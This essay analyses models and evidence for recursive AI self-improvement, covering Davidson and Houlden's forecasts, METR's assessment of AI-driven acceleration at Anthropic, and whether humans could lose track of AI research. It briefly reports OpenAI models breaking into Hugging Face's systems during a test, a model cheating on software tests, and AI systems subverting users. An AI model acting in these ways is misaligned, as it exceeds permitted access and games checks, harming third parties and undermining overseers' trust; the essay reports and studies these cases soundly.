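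Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 further neutrons, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out immediately, the same ratio would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky described three possibilities for the corresponding ratio in self-improving AI.

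If the ratio is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". In many computing problems, each equal step in performance requires several times as much computation as the last, so an AI trying to improve itself would soon make almost no further gains. If the ratio is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI speeds up the economy gradually. The argument for combustion is that the world has long been full of clever people reinvesting their discoveries, and its economy has grown roughly exponentially. If the ratio is well above 1, the result is an explosion. In support of this possibility, Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to produce *Homo erectus*. Humans have also never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to give themselves faster neurons, as an AI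 could use its discoveries to give itself faster processors.

These arguments cannot be weighed against one another because evolution, economies and search problems are too different, and Yudkowsky himself asked for formal return-on-investment curves. Researchers have since produced such curves for a quantity that is easier to measure than intelligence.

### The model in use now

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a simplified, hypothetical laboratory to explain how AI could improve itself at an escalating rate. In this laboratory, AI does all the research and the number of computers never changes. The paper measures the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of computers can do. Software here covers everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and the scaffold around the model.

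The laboratory begins with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but progress slows because each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before.

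If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two researchers write them in a month and a half. If the third takes four and a half, four researchers write them in just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and in the model efficiency becomes infinite eight months after the start. New ideas get harder to find in both laboratories. Because the workforce doubles each time, the outcome depends on whether the work needed for each doubling grows by more or less than a factor of two.

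The general version comes from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord starts from its central equation:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is now the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and the constant δ sets the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's efforts when they work at the same time. Doubling their number multiplies their output by only 2^λ. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage improvement that a given team can make in a month is divided by 2^β.

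As long as people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. Once AI does it, the amount of labour is the compute available, C, times the efficiency with which the software uses it, so L = C × A. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

If compute is fixed, this is the growth equation with exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β, that is, when the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are greater than 1.

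The toy laboratory has no crowding, so λ is 1. When the work needed triples with each doubling, β is 1.58, r is 0.63 and p is 0.42. When it grows by half with each doubling, β is 0.58, r is 1.71 and p is 1.42. But a modest amount of crowding would stop the second laboratory's explosion. If λ is 0.6, two researchers do only 1.5 times the work of one. Each doubling also needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, so the doubling time hardly changes and growth is almost exactly exponential.

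It would be a strange coincidence for r to equal exactly 1. But Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep growth near that threshold by putting up barriers when progress seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

Ord defines r as the exponent p, so the exploding laboratory has an r of 1.42 under his definition and 1.71 under Eth and Davidson's. Under both definitions, growth shifts from slowing to accelerating when r passes 1, so it is easy to confuse the two without noticing.

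### Estimates of r

The value of r can be estimated before AI takes over the research. When the number of human researchers grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows steadily too, at a rate where the extra labour exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of researcher numbers is then λ/β, which is r. So r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, whether humans or AI supply the effort.

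The best data come from image recognition. Eth and Davidson report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated r at about 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems between 2012 and 2022, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data needed in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Preliminary work suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

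Four of the five central estimates are above 1, and Eth and Davidson conclude that r probably is too. All five estimates use the number of researchers in a field as a stand-in for research effort. If the average researcher got better or worse over the years studied, or if a few laboratories made most of the progress, the true r could be quite different.

Five months later, Davidson and Houlden (2025) revised the figure in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They started from 1.4 and adjusted it step by step for the differences between past research on image recognition and a future laboratory run by AI.

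| Correction | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More capable AI | More efficient training also gives better models, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Improvements after training | Epoch's figure leaves out fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | Past researchers could run more experiments every year | 3 |
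| No growth in the scale of hardware | Each new scale used to bring a fresh supply of easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Easy ideas used up by 2030 | Returns should worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which puts the probability that progress would at first accelerate at about 60%. The corrections affect this result more than the data do. Without the correction for more capable AI, r would be about 0.6, well within the range where progress would fizzle out. Without any one of the three downward corrections, r would be above 1.5. Several of the corrections rest on judgement, as the paper acknowledges.

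### How fast and how far

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but doesn't by itself determine how fast progress is. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling after full automation takes a month and there is no crowding. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still becomes about thirty times better in a bit under a year. They think this is perhaps similar to how much leading AI systems were improving each year when they wrote, with more and better hardware also contributing. With an r of 3, the doublings take 30 days, then 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8.

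Davidson and Houlden added two more quantities, one of which is the jump in speed when AI takes over research. They define full automation as the point at which AI can replace every human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies the labour by 900. In their simplest model, software progress becomes only 15 times as fast, because of crowding and a fixed supply of computers for experiments. Five AI researchers in a survey expected all AI progress to become between 2 and 20 times faster. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 times for software, with a median of 8.

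The other quantity is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimate that training the first such AI would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years of learning. They then list ways in which the brain itself is a poor learner, such as getting too little data, much of it irrelevant to its work. Altogether they allow for between 6 and 16 factors of ten of improvement, and they call this guess a "massive remaining uncertainty". In their model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

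| Progress at the recent pace | Packed into one year | Packed into four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| More than 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of overall AI progress, half of which the authors attribute to software and half to compute. Making three years of progress in one year through software alone would therefore require six years' worth of software improvements. Three years separate GPT-2, which could barely stay on a subject, from the first version of ChatGPT. The authors expect that making thirty years of progress in one year would require a radically new approach to AI.

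The middle case is much less explosive than the name suggests. With every input at its median, software first doubles in about 11 days, roughly eight times faster than the three months it took before automation. The doubling time shrinks to just under 10 days, but after about eight doublings r falls below 1 and the doubling time starts to lengthen. Software doubles roughly 26 times in the first year, equivalent to a little over three years of AI progress, compared with 32 times if the doubling time had stayed at 11 days. Nearly all of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, and over the whole year the slowdown from worsening returns outweighs the acceleration from the feedback loop.

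If r stayed at 1.2 instead of falling, the same equations would reach infinity in about eleven months. Whether they produce a burst or a singularity therefore depends on the assumed decline in r. Davidson and Houlden admit that they chose one very specific form for this decline, which could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

Other forecasters expect either a smaller or a faster software explosion than Davidson and Houlden do. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that one could continue beyond a tenfold improvement. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, has a median forecast faster than about 80% of the outcomes in Davidson and Houlden's model. In 2026, Davidson and Houlden wrote a working paper with the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek on when automated AI research produces explosive growth. According to Ord, the model in that paper, like the earlier one, assumes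 AI that can do research as well as a human and measures computational efficiency.

### Diminishing returns

Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that lack enough support. He defines the singularity as accelerating growth in AI's general intelligence that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Few things grow like that for long, so he gives the hypothesis a low initial probability and requires strong evidence before raising it. He cites a well-known hyperbolic model in which world population became infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

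Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research wouldn't escape this, because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever is working on it. Even a slow decline in research productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

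The model already accounts for that decline through β. The decline can continue forever without stopping the acceleration, as in the toy laboratory, where each doubling needed 50% more papers than the last. Thorstad would have to show that β is greater than λ, and one of his own examples suggests the opposite. Between 1971 and 2014, Moore's law went through about 21 doublings, while the research effort behind it rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. That makes r about 5. This value doesn't carry over to software, because chips also need factories and capital, but it shows that an eighteenfold fall in research productivity is compatible with very high returns.

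Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long the growth could last. Like Turing's computer, an r above 1 today is evidence about only one stage of progress, and the hypothesis needs r to stay above 1 through many tenfold improvements. Davidson and Houlden accept much of this by assuming that r declines, and the 20% probability they give to ten years of progress in one year is not a confident prediction.

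Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, however, which weakens the comparison for those two games.

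This is a serious problem for Chalmers, whose thesis is about intelligence. It is less serious for the efficiency model, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same computers, however intelligent each copy is. But it could still undermine the correction for more capable AI, which doubled r from 1.4 to 2.8. If better training improves an AI's research less than Davidson and Houlden assume, r may well fall below 1.

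### Whether experiments hold everything up

Thorstad's other objection is that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a procedure becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the procedure is only ten times faster. Yudkowsky's partial answer was that an intelligent agent, unlike a pile of uranium whose reaction is slowed by a control rod, looks for ways around whatever is slowing it down. How well that would work depends on the bottleneck, and in AI research the obvious one is computing power for experiments. A million AI researchers could come up with a million ideas for training a model but have only enough computers to test a few hundred.

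Davidson and Houlden treat labour and compute as the two inputs to research and assume that each accounts for half of software progress. This halves the effective value of λ. With their median values of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, r would be 2.4 if labour were the only input, but including compute lowers it to 1.2. The exponent p falls to 1.05, so growth is barely faster than exponential.

This answer could change completely under a different assumption about the *elasticity of substitution*, economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. Davidson and Houlden set it to 1, so more labour always speeds up research, even with the same computers, although each addition helps less than the last. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of computers limits how much research any number of AI researchers can do. Once they reach that limit, extra labour adds nothing, the exponent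 falls to 1 − β, and growth becomes slower than exponential however small β is.

Most replies to this objection describe how researchers might get more out of the same machines. Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of computers can run more experiments each year. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* guessed that with a tenth of the compute they would work about 40% more slowly, a much smaller loss than a strict bottleneck would cause. Davidson and Houlden argue that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the training of a leading model. Because those models have grown along with the supply of computers, laboratories haven't been able to run more of these experiments, yet software has still improved quickly.

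That last observation can also be used against them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in 2025 from data on leading AI laboratories. They found that labour and compute are substitutes in their baseline specification, but complements in one that allows for the growing size of leading models. If they are complements, labour can't make up for a shortage of compute. The choice between the specifications depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models, and past data from a few laboratories can't settle that. The 60% probability of acceleration therefore depends on an elasticity that nobody has yet measured reliably.

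### Whether retraining takes too long

If software began to double every ten days, most of those doublings would have to wait for the next training run, because training a leading model takes months.

Davidson and Houlden reply that researchers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. A model that needs half as much computation can train in half the time on the same computers. In a variant of their forecast, researchers use one doubling of software efficiency to halve training time whenever the pace of progress doubles. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of software efficiency, it now doubles after six. Progress accelerates more slowly, but the forecast's probabilities change by no more than two percentage points.

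The variant answers the objection only if training can keep getting shorter. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum, which by his theorem would rule out infinite growth. That matters less to Davidson and Houlden's forecast, which covers only a year and has a ceiling anyway. A one-week minimum would leave room for fifty generations in that year, but a three-month minimum would leave room for only four, and most of the improvement would then have to come from changes that don't require retraining.

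### More copies are not a better mind

The model also describes a different event from the one Good had in mind. In his argument, each machine is more intelligent than the last, whereas in the equation with L = C × A, each improvement lets the same computers do more research of the same quality. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion, and says that nobody has yet modelled an intelligence explosion proper. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on intelligence, and presumably would whenever that was more productive.

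Davidson and Houlden try to account for gains in intelligence by converting them into an equivalent increase in the number of AI copies. If a more capable AI speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as one doubling of software. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to about 1.7 such doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, so they use 2. The conversion keeps the equation simple, but it assumes that enough copies of a weaker researcher can always match a stronger one. A thousand competent mathematicians might never find a proof that one exceptional mathematician would find.

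Ord also thinks efficiency could overstate what AI can do. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. He thinks performance may level off on tasks with no clear way to score the result, even with unlimited computing power. Some AI research is easy to score, such as making a program run faster. Deciding which line of research will still matter in two years is much harder to score. If AI stayed poor at that, the extra copies would mostly produce more of the research that was already easy to automate.

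## How much AI is speeding up its own development

No laboratory has handed all of its research to AI, so nobody can yet measure r in the situation the model describes. By late 2026, though, researchers could measure how much AI was helping the people who build it. Reports of their results often mix up three claims: that AI does much of the work of AI research, that progress has become faster, and that AI makes progress faster each year than the year before.

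An intelligence explosion requires AI to keep increasing the pace of its own development, which is also the hardest thing to test. A laboratory could let AI write nearly all its code and advance no faster than before if coding had never limited its progress. If progress did speed up, the cause could be that the laboratory bought more computers. AI could also double the pace once without raising it any further.

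### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on pace comes from a single investigation of a single company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's staff worked on the investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. The evidence included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to METR's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it access to their models.

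The main published measurement uses Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and its team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

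Evidence that progress is faster does not by itself show that AI is the cause. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing more quickly, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, along with METR's warning that this number is very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic without AI would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace, and AI multiplies that by roughly 1.7.

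The timing offers some support, since the scores began to climb more steeply at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the steeper climb, but Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR doubted any of them could explain why it lasted.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the deleted material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up. Without those reasons, readers have to take METR's word for the 80% figure. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and hasn't seen the full version.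 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued, plausibly, that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster too.

The published test scores can also be read as showing a smaller speed-up. Ord points out that Claude Mythos, a model from spring 2026, had a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he gets a speed-up factor of only about 1.4. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR never based its conclusion mainly on the scores, which were just the part of its reasoning that Anthropic left in. Rodriguez reports both views. Shlegeris is right about how METR reached its figure, but the main evidence wasn't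 published, so his reply can't persuade anyone who wants to see it.

thezvi has a better answer to the sceptics. The public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but Anthropic's newer internal models don't fit that story. METR had scores for three of them, whose training runs finished between July and October. Even Ord's figure leaves some acceleration, so the dispute is mostly about its size.

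The choice of comparison period may also exaggerate the speed-up. Anthropic's early progress could have been unusually slow, and its speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models instead of its own past. METR thought Anthropic might have been catching up, or might have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did. The index also favours tasks with answers that a computer can check, which could exaggerate progress on messier work. It can also understate progress. For example, it shows little acceleration in mathematics during a period when AI solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and selections of tests, and almost every version still gave a result near two.

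### Whether Anthropic's own figures disagree

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes an early-warning threshold based on a doubling in the rate of progress. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the doubling must plausibly come from AI automating that research.

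In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't believe the speed had doubled. Benzinga (2026) adds that the company had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests no longer registered further gains. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document on tests and risks published with the model), Anthropic again found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

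| Source of the estimate | Speed-up | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August | Less than 2 | The company's own assessment |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 | The company's own assessment |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 | Index scores without the newest internal models |
| METR's index figure, November | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Index scores including the newest internal models |
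| Ord's reading of the scores | About 1.4 | An allowance for Mythos's larger training run |

These figures conflict less than the headlines suggested. A figure of 1.9 is consistent with "at least 1.5", and the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding models that Anthropic had not released. METR's figure of two also covers the increase in pace from all causes, while the card addressed a lasting increase caused by AI. If METR's 80% is right, AI's own contribution is the factor of about 1.7 calculated above, which is close to the figures in both cards.

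METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about whether they had crossed the threshold, which it thought plausible. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it worked through Anthropic's private numbers. That is less than two, but no measurement here is nearly precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

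Anthropic changed its position within a week. In its amended share prospectus of 10 November, it declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) argues that both can be true, since the card covers one model and the prospectus the direction of the company's research. Under the policy, expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold, so the announcement contains a forecast and is not a second measurement confirming METR's.

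### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so one Claude model may have judged another's work, and an error common to both would go unnoticed. Even perfect ratings would measure only who does the work, not how much faster research goes. If Claude's 26% took no staff time and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed, research would be about 35% faster.

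METR's estimate of the speed-up is much larger than that. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, which is that most of the gain comes from people working with AI and much less from research AI does alone. Rodriguez quotes one researcher who credited promising new directions to colleagues who could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". A person still leads that work, so it might add nothing to Claude's 26%, but it could speed up research a great deal.

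OpenAI's comparable claim is about the types of task its AI can do. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had still intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as "making strong progress" towards it. Neither the intern nor the goal is a measure of how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

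A few outside researchers have tested the quality of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July, Kirgis and co-authors gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few for a general conclusion, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Still, the result fits Ord's worry about tasks that are hard to score.

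### From busier researchers to faster progress

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Nobody takes this to mean that they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect on research by assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption is doubtful because a program that takes no effort to write may be one that nobody would have bothered to write before.

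The staff's own estimates are far higher. In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered this very weak evidence because, according to Infobae, people answered with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

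METR already had reason to distrust such answers. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial in which software developers felt faster with AI but took 19% longer to finish their work. The tools of 2026 are much better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but developers may still misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, published in May, METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

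The meaning of "12 times as productive" is unclear. Anthropic had earlier reported a fourfold gain for Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict interpretation of that figure, under which Anthropic would be indifferent between having the AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, without tiring. Finishing a chore four times as fast would not meet that standard if the employee then had to wait a day for an experiment.

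Cotra takes the staff's claims more seriously because she arrives at a similar number by working backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Software would have to improve three times as fast to produce that doubling, given Davidson and Houlden's even split between compute and software and no change in how fast compute grows. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, since AI may not be responsible for all of the speed-up. If researchers and computers for experiments matter equally to software, and the computers don't change, research labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or between four- and ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the necessary gain today at perhaps tenfold. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

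The agreement with the polls is less impressive than it looks, because her answer depends heavily on its inputs. If she started from Ord's 1.4 instead of 2, software would have to improve only 1.8 times as fast, and labour would have to rise about threefold before allowing for the loss of easy ideas. If researchers contribute two-thirds of software progress instead of half, tripling the pace of software progress takes about five times the labour instead of nine. Her reasoning does show convincingly that a modest increase in overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Anyone who finds a tenfold gain in labour unbelievable therefore has reason to doubt a doubling of overall progress.

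### Whether the pace keeps rising

METR's figure of 1.9 compares the growth rates before and after October 2025. If the later rate was constant, Anthropic sped up once and then kept the new pace, whereas a steadily rising pace would mean that scores rose faster in the second half of the year than in the first. METR saw hints that some growth rates had recently increased again, and lists them among the reasons its estimate might be too low, but the public version doesn't contain enough evidence to establish a trend.

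Public data across all companies suggest that the best released models began improving faster in 2024 and have kept about the same pace since. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Its later estimate, using data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's internal doubling could still be real, because Epoch's index leaves out unreleased models, and one company can gain on the others without raising the top score much.

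The change in 2024 came too early for AI to explain it. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst argues that it came at least 18 months before AI coding tools were useful. He suspects that laboratories were expanding expensive new training methods from a very low starting point, which would give a temporary boost. METR's result should also be read with caution, because an index of this kind has nearly doubled its rate before with little or no help from AI.

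To stay at double speed, a laboratory has to keep increasing its research effort. If r is 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, effort has to grow about 1.8-fold for every doubling of software efficiency. A laboratory that doubles its software efficiency once a year therefore needs 1.8 times as much effort each year, and one that doubles it twice a year needs about 3.2 times as much. Hiring can't keep up with that. Cotra also argues that the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate. If Anthropic is still moving at double speed in late 2027 without faster growth in compute, its AI will almost certainly have become much more useful to its researchers by then.

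*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, examines whether AI can keep accelerating its own development. In METR's summary, the question is whether feedback effects could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If AI does all of a laboratory's work, the answer depends on whether r is above 1. Acceleration is harder to interpret while people still do part of the work, because each task they hand over to AI also brings a gain. A laboratory that hands over more tasks every month will speed up every month, even if r is below 1. Those gains stop when no tasks are left to hand over, and progress would then begin to slow if r is below 1.

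A lack of acceleration doesn't prove that r is low, because a laboratory with an r well above 1 could still have all its work waiting for the few decisions that people make. METR looked for such obstacles and found no sign that a shortage of ideas, computers or data would prevent further progress within twelve months. It isn't confident of this, and its view changed several times as it got more information.

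Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Both forecasts depend on how hard the remaining tasks will be to hand over, which nobody has measured. The share rose from 1% to 26% in six months, but that rise may have started with the easiest tasks.

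*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that test scores may not reflect how much automation happens in practice, and proposes that companies track their own operations. Its measures include how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert the people using them, and capital's share of spending on AI research. If a company spends more and more on computers relative to salaries, machines may be replacing labour. A record of researchers' time would show which tasks people still do, and so where progress is likely to get stuck.

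Chan and colleagues want companies and outside organisations to start keeping such records, with support from governments. METR saw some of this material at Anthropic, including headcount and spending on agents, but the public did not. To find out whether the loop sustains itself, researchers would need figures from several laboratories, collected over a period long enough to include a time when the share of work done by AI had stopped rising. They would then need to check whether progress still got faster during that time.

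## What it would mean for humans to lose track

The self-improvement sense of the singularity requires that people lose the ability to follow AI research, which could keep getting faster without that happening. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gives the boldest account of how people would lose track. He believed that nobody could foresee a world shaped by superhuman minds, and that science-fiction writers had noticed this first because their work was to extrapolate from technology. In his account, they had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but by 1993 it seemed close, and even the interplanetary empires in their stories seemed to belong to a time after humans.

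Vinge based his reasoning on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests each design on living animals, whereas people can imagine a plan and drop it if it would fail, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines able to simulate plans much faster than people would leave them as far behind as people have left other animals. Vinge considered superhuman minds essential to the singularity. Without them, he expected only a glut of technology that society would never properly absorb.

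### Knowing who will win without knowing the moves

The strong form of Vinge's claim, that the future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable, goes too far. Yudkowsky illustrated that form with Deep Blue, but his own chess example in Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence* shows the problem with it. He can't foresee the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. If Kasparov played a lesser grandmaster, Yudkowsky would guess the same move for either player in any given position, the best one he could find himself. Yet he would confidently predict that Kasparov would win, and a draw or a loss would count against that prediction.

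He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but can predict the arrival, knowing only that the friend wants to get there, plans competently and knows the roads. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, makes the general claim that the more intelligent a program is, the less sure we are of its exact actions and the surer we are of the outcome. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, couldn't foresee its moves but knew that it would try to win.

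This disproves the claim that nobody can know anything about a greater mind. But an observer can predict only the result the agent is aiming for, and only if the observer knows what that is. The rules of chess define both Kasparov's goal and the moves he may make, but few other activities define goals and permitted actions so clearly.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a real case of the same kind. The models were taking a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, whose comments Shivam relays, said that they never deviated from the objective of getting a high score. Anyone who knew that objective could have predicted that the models would try to score well, but not that they would break into another company's systems, in about 17,600 separate actions over several days. Those actions caused the harm, whereas in chess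 only the result matters.

### Predicting the next system

People need at least five abilities to keep track of AI's progress: predicting what the next system will be able to do, measuring what the current one can do, understanding how it works, checking its output, and deciding in time whether to continue. They could lose one of these abilities and keep the others.

If people lost the ability to predict, their forecasts of the next model would be no better than guesses. That hasn't happened. According to Shivam, METR's time horizon rose from about four minutes for a Claude model of March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. Forecasters can extend that curve to estimate how long a task the next model may be able to complete, though they can't use it to predict which new tasks the model will master.

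Forecasts of the pace of research have been worse. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's estimate in November was about two times. Those are large errors by well-informed people, but forecasters of ordinary economic growth make large errors too. Vinge expected a much more abrupt change. He thought the runaway might surprise even the researchers who started it, and he imagined them protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters".

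### Measuring the present one

People would lose the ability to measure if they could not build a test that shows what a finished system can do. Of the five abilities, this one has weakened most visibly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* explains that METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because only five of the 228 tasks in its test suite are that long. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that range. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* carries an earlier METR statement that the suite had too few long tasks to put a confident upper limit on that model's time horizon.

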